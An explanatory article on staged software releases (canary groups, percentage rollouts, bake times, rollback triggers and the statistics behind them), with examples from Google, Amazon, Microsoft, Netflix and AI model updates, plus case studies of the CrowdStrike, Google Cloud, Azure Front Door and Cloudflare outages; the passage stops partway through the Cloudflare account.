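# Canary releases and percentage rollouts for AI model updates

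## What a staged release is, and the four conditions it depends on

A staged release puts a software change into use gradually. A company runs the new version for a small share of its traffic or users, compares the results with those from the rest, and then either widens the release or reverses the change. Large web companies have done this for years. App stores offer the method to outside developers, Tesla releases driving software in a similar way, and AI companies now release some model updates in stages.

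Engineers often call a staged release a canary release, after the caged birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. The first users of a new version give early warning only because the change reaches them earlier. They are usually no more sensitive to its faults than other users, whereas a canary is more sensitive to gas than a miner.

### Why companies do not rely on tests alone

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running reliable services, gives two reasons to check software on live users even after it has passed its tests: a test environment is never identical to the live one, and tests probably do not cover every situation. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, once released a change that had passed all its tests but caused errors when the old and new versions ran side by side. The versions ran together in the live system because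 its servers switch over a few at a time, but they had never done so in the test environment, where each service ran on a single server.

Changes of this sort triggered most of the outages that Google reviewed from 2010 to 2017. *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorts thousands of the company's written reviews from those years by what set each outage off. New program versions triggered 37%, changes to configuration (the settings a program reads) triggered 31%, and hardware triggered 2%. These figures cover only one company and stop in 2017, but they explain why engineers concentrate on the moment of release. About two thirds of the outages began with a change Google had made deliberately, at a known time and on known machines.

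### The basic terms, and one change followed through

The canary group is the small share of traffic, machines, cars or users that receives a change first, for a limited time, so that engineers can evaluate it. The control group is the traffic or users still on the old version. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, lists several ways to choose the first users: a random sample, the company's own employees, a single region, or a selection by user profile.

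A percentage rollout releases a change to more users in steps, with a decision at each step. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a week-long schedule for iPhone and Mac apps, in which the update goes to 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, then to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. The schedule continues automatically unless the developer pauses it. On Android, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, the percentage stays the same until the developer raises it.

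Bake time, which some companies call a soak period, is the waiting period at one step before the rollout may widen. Rollback means returning users to the previous version. A rollback trigger is a rule, set in advance, that stops or reverses a rollout when a measured value crosses a limit. For example, *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that runs a statistical test every hour and reverses the rollout if a metric has become significantly worse.

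Many companies also use feature flags, which are switches in a program's configuration. Engineers can install new code with the flag off, turn the flag on for a few users, and turn it off again without rolling back the software, as AWS notes.

Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, has published the steps its changes go through. Suppose an engineer wants to change how a storage service handles requests.

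1. The engineer writes a design document, and senior experts must approve it before work starts.
2. The engineer writes the code together with tests for it, and a colleague reviews both.
3. Larger tests follow in staging environments. One of their purposes is to check that the change can be rolled back safely.
4. A rollout tool installs the change on a few copies of the service. These are the canary group, and the remaining copies are the control group.
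5. A separate program, the Canary Analysis Service, compares the two groups on measures such as crashes and failed requests and returns a pass or a fail. After a fail, the tool pauses or reverses the step and the service's owners receive an alert.
6. After a pass and a bake time, the change goes to a larger wave of locations. No new wave may start at night or on a weekend. The whole rollout typically takes a week.

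The comparison in step 5 is narrower than a health check. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a service that checks whether the canary group is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether the system is healthy in absolute terms. The service gives no confidence score, so that the rollout tool can act on the verdict without interpreting it.

Monitoring continues after the change is fully rolled out. If something breaks later, staff are instructed to reverse any recent change they cannot rule out as the cause. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* likewise says to roll back first and diagnose afterwards when problems occur during a rollout.

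### Four practices that resemble a canary release

A canary release is most easily confused with an A/B test, because both split live users between two versions and compare the results. Google calls canarying effectively a form of A/B testing. But a company runs an A/B test to learn which version users prefer or use more, and a canary release to find out whether a change has broken something. For A/B tests, Microsoft advises its experimenters to start from a hypothesis that their metrics could prove false. *Canary Release* also says that an A/B test takes days and a canary takes minutes or hours, though Google Cloud's week-long rollouts are an exception.

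One rollout can serve both purposes in turn. A/B tests also usually begin with a small percentage. According to *SQR* (2018), experimenters at LinkedIn used more than 300 different sequences of percentages in 2015, and the company later allowed only 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) explains that the steps below 50% exist mainly to limit risk, while the even split gives the most precise measurement. It is therefore better to catch crashes in the early steps and wait until the later ones to learn what users like.

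In a blue/green deployment, a company keeps two complete copies of a system, one serving users and one standing by. Engineers install the new version on the idle copy and then switch all traffic to it. They can easily undo the release by switching the traffic back, but the company pays for twice the machines, and any fault reaches every user at once. If engineers move the traffic over gradually instead, this becomes a canary release.

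A before/after comparison has no control group. The new version replaces the old one completely, and engineers compare measurements from before the change with measurements from after it. Most of those measurements change over time even without a release. After a Monday release, for example, engineers may be comparing a working day with a weekend.

Traffic teeing copies live requests to the new version and discards its answers, so users see only the old version's answers. The traffic is realistic, but Google warns that the two versions can still affect each other, for example through a shared cache (a store of recent results) that makes the new version look faster than it is. Teeing also cannot show how a chatbot conversation with the new version would have gone, because the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer.

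### What a model update can change

For a language model, "the new version" may mean several things. A model update here is any change that alters a model's behaviour for users, and it can touch five parts of the system:

- **Weights.** These are the numbers a model learns in training. New weights amount to a new model, with habits of its own: Claude Opus 4.7, from the AI company Anthropic, was noticeably wordier than its predecessor.
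- **System prompt.** This is standing text that the operator puts in front of every conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to limit the length of answers in Claude Code, its programming assistant, and the line made the assistant worse at coding.
- **Default settings.** These apply unless the user changes them. A month earlier Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, and users complained that it seemed less intelligent.
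- **Routing.** These rules decide which servers or which model handle a request. In August 2025 a routing error affected 16% of requests to one Claude model in the worst hour.
- **Serving software.** This is everything that runs the model and turns its calculations into text. A fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips, affected another Claude model for almost two weeks.

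The examples for weights, system prompt and defaults come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and those for routing and serving software come from InfoQ (2025). A change to any of the five can alter what users receive, but only a change of weights looks from outside like the release of a new model. If a company staged only new weights, many changes that could affect users would still reach everyone at once. Google's outage figures show a similar risk in ordinary software, where configuration changes caused almost as many outages as new programs.

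### The argument for staging, and how each premise can fail

The case for releasing in stages rests on four premises:

1. The first group resembles the rest of the users.
2. If the change does harm, the harm shows in something the company measures.
3. It shows before the next widening of the rollout.
4. Rollback restores the earlier state.

If all four conditions hold, a bad change harms few people, and only briefly. The harm is roughly proportional to the product of three quantities: the share of traffic on the new version, the fraction of that traffic affected by the fault, and the time until rollback. Suppose a service gets a million requests an hour, a new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles, and engineers need half an hour to notice and reverse the change. A full release would spoil 100,000 requests, compared with 5,000 for a release to 5% of traffic.

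This arithmetic treats all failures as equal and countable. Google uses a similar model and notes that it does not cover incidents such as a data leak, where a single failure may be serious and a rollback can't undo it.

Some evidence suggests that the method works in practice, but it is weaker than one might expect. Davidovič and Beyer say Google's canary service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and report that teams without it have noticeably more of them. They also admit that they struggled to measure its effect, because prevented outages can't be observed. Teams that adopt such a tool may well be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

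Each premise can fail, and in ordinary software each regularly does.

*The first group must be representative.* Many performance faults appear only under heavy load, for instance when two requests block each other while trying to change the same record. If a team releases new database code for a web shop at four in the morning, when few customers are online, the code can pass the canary stage despite such a fault. The fault then appears in the busy evening hours, when the new version may already be running everywhere. One remedy Google recommends is to run different steps in different parts of the world, so that the rollout covers different hours and different mixes of traffic.

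A staged release depends on *a visible signal of harm*. Suppose the same shop's new version displays wrong prices. Error codes and response times, the measures Google prefers for a simple web service, stay normal, so the company learns of the fault from its customers. Language models seem especially prone to this kind of failure, since an answer can arrive on time but have wrong or harmful content (semantic harm).

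*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incident records at Microsoft up to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap is probably because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But many of the monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service, and it was often users who reported invalid model outputs.

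A staged release depends on problems showing up before the rollout reaches everyone. If each step lasts thirty minutes but the software encodes video and takes hours per film, the rollout can reach every machine before the new version has finished a single job. Google therefore advises that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work, which helps only if engineers know how long the relevant unit is. Some defects appear only in particular circumstances, and Google Cloud finds that a bad rollout is still the most likely cause of an incident even when it caused no trouble at first.

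*Rollback must restore the earlier state.* Suppose a new version compresses the data it saves to disk. If engineers find a fault and reinstall the old version, it cannot read those data. *Escaping Version Skew* (Ostrow, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI engineer, describes a similar case in which rollback increased the number of errors because data written by the new version were still in a shared cache. On phones, rollback may not be possible. When a developer halts a staged rollout on Google's app store, no further users receive the update, but those who already have it keep it.

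Engineers can often meet this last condition by planning for it. AWS splits a change of data format into two releases. The first enables every server to read the new format while still writing the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. AWS can reverse either release separately, but once servers have written data in the new format, it can no longer return to the version it ran before both releases. For this reason, it usually waits a few days between the two.

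## How the numbers decide whether a release goes on

At every step of an automated rollout, a program compares the same measurements for the canary group and the control group. Depending on the result, the rollout tool widens the release, pauses it for an engineer to review, or rolls it back. Whether a fault shows up in time, or at all, depends largely on what engineers measure and how they compare it.

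### Counting errors by version

Google gives the example of a small web service that looks up product prices, where a defect in a new version makes 20% of its requests fail. If everyone gets the new version, 20% of all requests fail, which nobody can overlook. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, the overall error rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%. That is nearly invisible on a graph of the whole service and may look the same as errors from other sources. An engineer watching only this graph could easily let the rollout continue.

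The fault becomes obvious once the monitoring system counts errors separately for each version. The new version has an error rate of 20%, while the old one has a rate close to zero. The new version's rate is also roughly what all users would see after a full release.

The measurement interval can also distort the comparison. Suppose a canary stage lasts 30 minutes, but the monitoring system reports errors over the past hour. If an unrelated event causes errors shortly before the stage begins, the hourly figure still includes them, and the tool may reject a good release. Google therefore advises measuring over intervals no longer than the canary stage.

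Even a careful comparison can miss a fault that harms both groups. The two versions often share databases and networks, so a new version that overloads a shared database may slow down the old version too, making the groups look equally bad. Engineers therefore also need absolute limits on the service as a whole.

### Error budgets

The usual absolute limit is a service-level objective (SLO), a target for how well a service should work over some period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows, in this case 0.1% of requests.

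The service in the earlier example handles a million requests an hour, or 720 million in 30 days, so its error budget would be 720,000 failures. The full release would use about 14% of the month's budget by spoiling 100,000 requests, and the release to 5% of traffic would use 0.7% by spoiling 5,000.

A team can use the budget to decide how much risk to take with a release. Google advises teams to release as quickly as they can while meeting the target. A very small canary group could run permanently. If a service normally achieves 99.95% against a target of 99.9%, a version that gets 0.05% of traffic could fail on every request and the service would still meet its target.

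This deliberately crude model assumes that traffic is even over time and that the team can use all of its spare budget for releases. Google still recommends a simple model because, in its experience, elaborate ones need constant adjustment and bring no real benefit.

### How Google and Netflix reach a verdict

Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. For each comparison, a rollout tool specifies which machines run the new version, which run the old one, and what period to compare. According to Davidovič and Beyer, the service needs at least five minutes of data in practice.

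The analysis consists of separate checks, each of which takes one metric from both groups and applies a statistical function that returns a pass or a fail. One check might test whether the new version crashes significantly more often, and another whether it uses a similar amount of memory. If any check fails, the whole release fails. Engineers can also include other parts of the system in the analysis. For example, a change to the user-facing part of a website may cause trouble in the servers behind it, so the service can compare the servers that receive requests from the new version with those that receive them from the old one.

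Most engineers do not know how much variation is normal for their own service, so by default the Canary Analysis Service works this out from earlier releases. It runs many tests of different strictness and records how often similar releases pass each one. If a metric regularly differs by more than 1% between the groups, the service soon stops treating that as a failure, but it takes longer to do so for a difference of 10%.

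This spares teams a lot of work, but it also creates problems. If engineers keep retrying a release that failed for a good reason, the service eventually treats the fault as normal. It is most lenient with metrics that have no history. It can also be too strict with an improvement. For example, a version that takes twice as long per request but does a much better job could fail in one location after another.

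Kayenta is open-source software that Google and Netflix developed together. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe using it to compare two sets of newly started servers, typically three with the new version and three with the old, while the servers already in use stay as they are. A server that has been running for weeks has a full cache and may answer faster for that reason alone, so comparing a new server with it would partly measure how long each had been running.

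Kayenta tests each metric separately and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, using weights the team has chosen. A successful score continues the rollout and a failing score triggers a rollback. If the score is in between, the decision can go to a person.

Kayenta works inside Spinnaker, a program that manages releases. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests three one-hour runs, each with at least 50 data points per metric. The release fails immediately if any run scores below 75, and the last run must score at least 95. Suppose a team gives errors a weight of 60, response time 30 and memory use 10, with one metric for each. If only the memory metric fails, the run scores 90, which is enough to continue but too low for the last run. If only the response-time metric fails, the run scores 70 and the release fails immediately.

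A combined score can hide a serious fault, because a group of many metrics still passes when a single one fails. Spinnaker therefore lets teams mark a metric as critical, and a failure on that metric sets the whole score to zero.

There is little public evidence of how many incidents these tools prevent. The navigation company Waze, which uses Spinnaker, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019, *Canary analysis*). The article promotes the tool and doesn't explain how Waze reached the figure, but the estimate is not implausibly high. About two thirds of Google's outages began with a new program version or a configuration change. If Waze's incidents have similar causes, its estimate implies that canaries would catch fewer than half of those that start with a change.

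Google's team also tried to measure its service's value by searching reports of large outages for those the service could have prevented but did not. If an extra feature would have prevented an outage that cost $10 million, the team credited that feature with $10 million once it was built. This method helps the team decide what to build next, but it provides little information about how many outages the service already prevents.

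### Finding the release that caused a fault

The comparisons so far assume that engineers know which change they are judging. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes a monitoring system for Microsoft's Azure cloud, reports that Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day. About 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several on the same day. If machines begin to fail after one update, the real cause may be another update or faulty hardware.

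Gandalf therefore starts with the faults and works back to the release:

1. It sorts error messages into types and forecasts how often each type should occur, based on the past 30 days. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly.
2. It looks at what changed on each affected machine. A fault soon after an update counts as evidence against that update. If the same fault also occurred before the update, this counts in the update's favour.
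3. It calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received the update. If the share is low, the update is probably not the cause.
4. It estimates how serious the problem is from the number of machines, clusters and customers affected. A classifier, trained on past releases and engineers' feedback about them, then decides whether the rollout should stop.

Microsoft's Gandalf system runs this analysis at two speeds. The fast version uses faults from within an hour before or after an update and produces a decision in about five minutes. The slow version covers 30 days and takes about three hours. It is needed for delayed failures, such as when a network update made operating systems crash 24 to 72 hours after installation. Gandalf traced those crashes to the right update even though many other updates were rolling out in the same clusters.

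Microsoft's own staff measured Gandalf's results. Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on customers' host machines. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Its recall, the share of bad releases it caught, was 100%. Of the rollouts it stopped, 99.2% had not yet reached the main production environment.

Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 regional rollouts of the services that manage the cloud and raised 39 alarms, two of which were false. It also missed two real problems. In one, the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty program reported a general timeout instead of a specific error.

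The perfect recall means only that no bad rollout of this kind led to a high-impact outage. It does not account for smaller faults or faults that nobody traced to a release. Gandalf also relies on engineers' knowledge of which errors matter, and they can give each type of error a weight from 0 to 100. When Li and colleagues removed the special weights for new error types in a test, recall fell by 73.2%.

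### Amazon's waiting periods

At Amazon, most releases go out without anyone watching them, according to an account by Clare Liguori, one of the company's engineers, reprinted in AWS (2021). The last manual approval is a colleague's code review before the rollout begins. Some teams use a checklist that includes whether existing monitoring covers the change and whether the team can roll it back without problems. Changes to configuration and feature flags go through the same kind of process as new code, with the same automatic rollback.

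When no one is watching a release, the bake times, or waits after each stage, become important. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes the usual values from Liguori's article. A release begins with a "one-box" stage, which uses the smallest possible unit, such as a single virtual machine, and then waits at least an hour. It waits at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions, while most customers are still on the old version, and at least two to four hours after each later wave.

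Amazon's teams can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular operation, before a bake time ends. Otherwise, a fault in a rarely used function might pass every stage because hardly anyone had called it.

### Which metrics work

Comparing everything that a system records works badly in practice. Davidovič and Beyer say that "good health metrics are surprisingly rare", and that a few strong metrics give much better results than many weak ones unless a team has studied its data in detail. Most of what Google's systems record is useful only for investigating narrow problems. Google suggests that teams rank their metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and use perhaps a dozen at most.

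A good metric stays stable while the system is healthy and changes sharply when it is not. For the price service in Google's example, the best metrics are error codes and response times, because users notice failed and slow requests. Processor use is a weaker choice because a new version may need more computing power and still serve everyone well, so checking it would often stop harmless releases.

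The metric should also respond to the change and to little else. The processor time a service spends on each request is a better metric than the machine's total processor use, which includes other programs. Error codes can mislead as well. A 404 code, which means that a page was not found, may result from a fault in the new version or from a wrong link posted on a popular website. Google leaves such codes out of the comparison and has a separate program check regularly that a particular page still loads.

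An SLO is often a good source of metrics, because it already describes what the company has promised its users. But an SLO usually covers a whole service. One component can fail badly in a small canary group and barely affect the service's overall metrics, so each component needs a few metrics of its own.

Some useful metrics need more data than a small canary group provides. Google suggests starting with clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding less certain metrics as the group grows. Engineers most need easily interpreted signals at the start, when they know least about the new version.

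All of these recommendations suit faults that leave a technical trace. The web shop with wrong prices, described earlier, would still pass.

### False alarms and misses

Every check needs a limit, and choosing one involves a trade-off. If a team stops a release whenever response times rise by 1%, it will stop many good releases because of ordinary variation. If it waits for a rise of 50%, it will let through changes that annoy users.

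Adding metrics makes false alarms more common. Suppose a team runs 12 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing when nothing is wrong. If a single failure stops the release, the team would stop about 46% of good releases (1 − 0.95¹²). Real metrics are usually somewhat correlated, which lowers the figure, but a team with many metrics still needs stricter limits for each one.

False alarms take time to investigate, and they also make engineers stop trusting the system. At Google, some teams ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Something similar happened at Microsoft when Gandalf stopped an update because of failures in a different component. The team responsible for the update said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated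 and found that the update was at fault.

Both companies responded by giving engineers more explanation. Google's service now gives a plain explanation of why a release failed, and Gandalf shows which faults occurred, where they occurred and how the numbers compare with those before the release. Li and colleagues found that engineers had difficulty accepting even accurate decisions without such evidence.

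Teams also differ in whether they would rather miss a fault or get a false alarm. At Microsoft, small teams had few people to investigate alarms, so they often wanted only those that were almost certainly real. Teams in charge of critical services wanted to catch every fault and accepted more false alarms. Microsoft took this second approach when it had to install urgent fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors, on millions of machines. It had enough engineers available to investigate every alarm.

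A team can test its pass/fail limits before relying on them. Davidovich and Chamley recommend comparing a version with itself, which should always pass, and then trying a version with a deliberate fault, which should fail. They also advise running the analysis for a while without letting it control releases, or having a person confirm each result. Waze had a person confirm the results in the pipeline it was testing.

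For a given test, a stricter limit lets fewer bad releases through but stops more good ones. More data can reduce both errors, but collecting it means exposing more users or waiting longer. Small changes in the quality of a model's answers may take very large samples to detect.

### Looking at the data more than once

Engineers want to stop a bad release quickly, so they tend to check the results repeatedly as data come in. With an ordinary statistical test, this makes false alarms much more likely.

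A single test at the 5% level, run at a time chosen in advance, has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two identical versions. If engineers run ten tests on separate sets of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. If they check the same accumulating data ten times, the chance is about 19%, lower because the checks overlap, and it rises with each further check.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that this was a practical problem at Netflix. Kayenta's tests were valid only if run once, but developers ran them repeatedly in the hope of catching faults early. The paper describes a simulation of 100 comparisons between two identical versions, with a test run after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. One standard test gave a false alarm in 64 of the comparisons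 and another in 57. The test proposed in the paper gave none.

The test is sequential, so it remains valid however often someone checks the results. To compare, for example, the delay between pressing play and the start of a film, the test draws a curve for each group showing the share of films that started within one second, within two seconds, and so on. It draws a band around each curve to allow for chance. If the bands separate at any point and the new version is slower there, the test reports a fault.

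The difference from an ordinary test lies in the width of the bands. An ordinary 95% band has a 95% chance of containing the true curve at one moment chosen in advance. A sequential band has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every moment from the first observation onwards. For n observations and an error level α, the band extends this far above and below the curve:

- Ordinary test: √(ln(2/α) / 2n)
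- Sequential test: 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 1,000 observations and a 5% error level, the ordinary band extends 4.3 percentage points in each direction and the sequential band extends 8.7. The sequential test needs about four times as much data to make its band equally narrow, but it lets engineers check the results after every observation and stop as soon as the bands separate. They can therefore catch a large fault very quickly, though a small one takes longer to detect than it would with a single, well-timed ordinary test.

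The test must also be able to end when nothing is wrong. Developers choose in advance how large a difference they are willing to ignore, and the test stops once it has shown that any difference is smaller than that. This choice lets them calculate the largest amount of data they might need.

Comparing whole curves rather than averages can also reveal when a new version makes the longest delays longer without changing the average. Such a fault would mainly affect people with slow connections, who are already more likely to give up on the service. The hourly test in the staged rollout framework of 2018 is also sequential, but it compares only averages and could miss this fault.

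Lindon and colleagues describe two real faults that the test caught. One new version of the Netflix app made films start more slowly, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. The typical (median) delay had increased by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. Another version prevented some devices from playing films. The test detected this after 11 seconds, without needing an error message, by measuring the time between successful starts, which had grown longer. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

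Netflix chose to publish these two successes, and it has an enormous number of viewers. The same test takes much longer for a rarely used device because there are few observations. A later paper, *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), uses regression to remove some of the variation unrelated to the new version. This shortened the canary tests in the paper.

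A sequential test corrects only for checking a metric repeatedly. If a team watches a dozen metrics, each one can still raise a false alarm, so the team needs a separate correction for the number of metrics.

### Computing the steps from a limit on harm

The size of each rollout step determines how many people a fault reaches before a rollback trigger stops the release. Most companies choose these sizes by custom, as LinkedIn did with its fixed sequence of percentages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) shows how to calculate them instead.

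A company first chooses a metric, such as revenue or time spent on a website. The effect on a user is the difference between that person's result with the new version and the result they would have had with the old one. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so the method estimates the effect from the control group. The company then sets two limits:

- **A budget, B.** This is the largest total loss that it will accept across everyone who receives the new version during the rollout.
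- **A risk tolerance, δ.** This is the highest acceptable probability that the total loss will reach the budget.

Before each step, the method uses the results so far to estimate how much harm the next group might suffer. It then chooses the largest group for which the risk of using up the budget stays within that step's share of δ. In a rollout of T steps with equal shares, each share is 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). The group never exceeds half of the users.

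The researchers' simulations, for example, used ten steps with 500 users each, a loss budget of 500 units, and a δ of 5%. Each step may therefore carry a risk of about 0.5%, which requires the budget to be at least 2.57 times the standard deviation of the total effect.

At first the company knows almost nothing about the new version. Under the starting assumptions in the simulations, the standard deviation for a group of m users is √(200m² + 20m). The first term reflects uncertainty about the average effect, which all users share, and the second reflects differences between individuals. Multiplying the standard deviation by 2.57 gives about 474 for 13 users, which is within the budget, and about 510 for 14 users, which exceeds it. So the first group has 13 users, or 2.6% of the 500.

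The size of the second group depends on the results from the first. Suppose the measured averages exactly match the new version's true effect. If the new version improves the metric by one unit per user, the second group can have 250 users, the maximum. If it lowers the metric by one unit per user, the second group has 139. The group is still this large because the first 13 users provide little information and the company has used only a small part of its budget. As the evidence and the losses build up, the next three groups have 139, 35 and 9 users. By then the company has lost about 335 of its 500 units.

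This method limits the damage but does not replace a rollback trigger. In the harmful case, an ordinary significance test would already show a clear difference after the second step, when the loss was about 152 units. A company could use the calculation to choose the size of each group and a sequential test to decide when to stop.

The method can also hold back part of the budget for later, which helps if engineers expect to find and fix faults during the rollout. In simulations where the new version was harmful at first and gradually became beneficial, holding back some of the budget made the whole rollout faster, because enough remained to expand quickly once the version had improved.

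Li, Mao and Bojinov ran 5,000 simulations for each of several kinds of data. For four of those kinds, the loss exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of runs, well below the permitted 5%. They also simulated individual users based on summary figures from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their steps without an explicit budget, but the steps were roughly the same as those the method produced when it saved part of the budget for later stages. This suggests the calculated steps are realistic, although a single release is weak evidence.

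The method failed in a fifth kind of simulation, in which the new version became more harmful at every step. Because the method estimates future harm from past results, it kept allowing groups that were too large, and the losses exceeded the budget more often than they should have. A fault that grows as more people use the new version could have the same effect in a real rollout.

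## When the first group is unlike everyone else

A canary group can give a false all-clear even when its members are perfectly ordinary users. A fault stays hidden if whatever sets it off does not happen in the group while engineers are watching. A representative group therefore has to resemble later use in four ways:

- **Who is in it.** The mix of customers, devices, regions and software versions should be close to that of the whole user base.
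- **What they ask of the system.** The group should use rare functions and send unusual inputs about as often as everyone else will.
- **When they use it.** The trial should include busy hours and regular events, such as a company's monthly billing run.
- **What state the system is in.** A server with a full cache, a customer with unusual settings or a chatbot conversation fifty messages long can expose a fault that a fresh start does not.

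These aims conflict with releasing quickly. A system needs more traffic for a fair trial when its requests vary widely, but a team that releases every day can't watch each version for a week. Simulated requests only partly make up for the missing traffic. Google finds that they exercise most of a program's code but reproduce its possible states poorly, and on a billing system they might charge real customers.

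### What random assignment does and does not secure

Random assignment gives every user the same chance of being in the canary group, so the canary and control groups differ only by luck, which matters less as the groups grow. Both groups also go through the same hours and events, so the comparison between them is fair, though it covers only what has happened so far.

In the service with a million requests an hour, a canary group that gets 5% of them handles 50,000 an hour. If one request in 100,000 triggers a fault, the group should have about one failure every two hours, and there is about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of none in the first hour. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the group needs about 300,000 requests, which takes six hours. As a rule of thumb, the number of requests needed for that 95% chance is three divided by the frequency of the trigger. Even then, a single failure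 would probably look like an ordinary error.

Rare inputs often come from only a few customers, which makes a canary more likely to miss them. If one customer sends all the requests that trigger a problem and engineers assign whole customers to groups, a 5% canary leaves that customer out 95% of the time. Assigning individual requests instead would put some of them in the canary, but the customer would then switch back and forth between versions, which can cause problems when a request depends on earlier ones, as in a conversation.

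A canary group of any size will miss a fault if the event that triggers it has not happened yet. Several large outages in recent years began this way. In others, the company had not staged the change that caused the outage.

### Code released in stages, data released at once

In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running its monitoring program, the Falcon sensor. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released files of detection rules, which tell the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, without these stages because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

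The underlying fault was in a program version from February 2024. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20 of them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed for almost five months:

1. In the tests, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.
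2. CrowdStrike released four rules of this type in March and April, and they worked normally because they did not use the 21st field either.
3. On 19 July it released a rule that required a particular value in that field. The program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

The program had gone through a staged release, but the rule file had not. The program's first users may well have been like the rest, but the rules it processed for them differed from the one that arrived in July. A canary group for the rule file would very probably have caught the fault, because computers that received the file crashed the next time Windows sent the program a notification of the relevant kind. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. It has since added a canary stage for rule files, with a bake time before each wider group, and lets customers choose when and where to install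 them.

Google Cloud had a similar outage in June 2025. On 29 May, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks customers' quotas and policies. According to Google's incident report, reposted by its customer Ventrata, the new code went out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a policy change could trigger it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system, which copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region (Google's report, quoted in Willison, 2025).

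Again, the code passed its staged release, but the data went out without one. A longer bake time would have helped only if a similar policy had arrived during it. Google noted that the feature lacked a flag that would have let engineers turn it on gradually. But even a flag would have exposed the fault early only if the first region already had a policy with blank fields. Sending the policy to one region first, or testing the new code with deliberately incomplete policies, would have been more reliable.

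### A crash after the health checks

Azure Front Door is Microsoft's system for delivering websites and apps from more than 200 locations. Each change to its configuration went through a pre-canary stage, a canary stage and then larger waves, and had to stay within limits on errors and response times at every stage. The system still failed twice in October 2025 (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*).

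Before the first failure, on 9 October, the protection system had correctly blocked some faulty configuration data. Engineers then cleaned up the blocked data by hand, outside the normal stages, which let it spread beyond the canary locations. It caused failures mainly in Europe and Africa.

On 29 October a faulty configuration passed every stage. Each server loaded it, began to use it for customers and reported success. The server then cleared the old configuration from memory, and a bug in this clean-up crashed the server. The health checks had therefore examined servers only in the short period before the clean-up. A worldwide rollout took about 5 to 10 minutes, so the configuration was everywhere before the crashes began.

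The completed rollout had also overwritten the "last known good" copy, kept for automatic rollback, with the faulty configuration. On each server, a crash of the main process took down everything else, and reloading hundreds of thousands of customer configurations took about 4.5 hours.

Microsoft now requires a server to finish all its processing before the next stage can start, so faults of this kind should show within 10 seconds. The company also added stages and lengthened the bake times, which initially raised the time for a worldwide rollout to about 45 minutes. Another safeguard, called Food Taster, is a separate process on every server that loads each new configuration before the processes that serve customers do. It is effectively a canary inside each machine and should catch configurations that crash on loading, but it receives no customer traffic, so it can't reveal a fault that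 only a customer's request would trigger. Microsoft has since finished deploying these changes.

### Cloudflare's instant configuration changes

Cloudflare, whose network protects and speeds up many websites, released new software in stages but sent configuration changes to all its servers within seconds. This led to two outages in less than three weeks.

The first outage began on 18 November 2025 with a change to database permissions. Every five minutes, a program queried the database to build a file for the model that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. After the change, the query returned duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it above the 200-feature limit in Cloudflare's software, which then failed. Most traffic took about three hours to recover.

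The database change was itself gradual. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again depending on where the query had run. Engineers at first suspected an attack. The gradual release gave no protection, because the harm appeared in a different system, where each new file went everywhere at once. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every visitor to their websites got a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots probably turned away real people.

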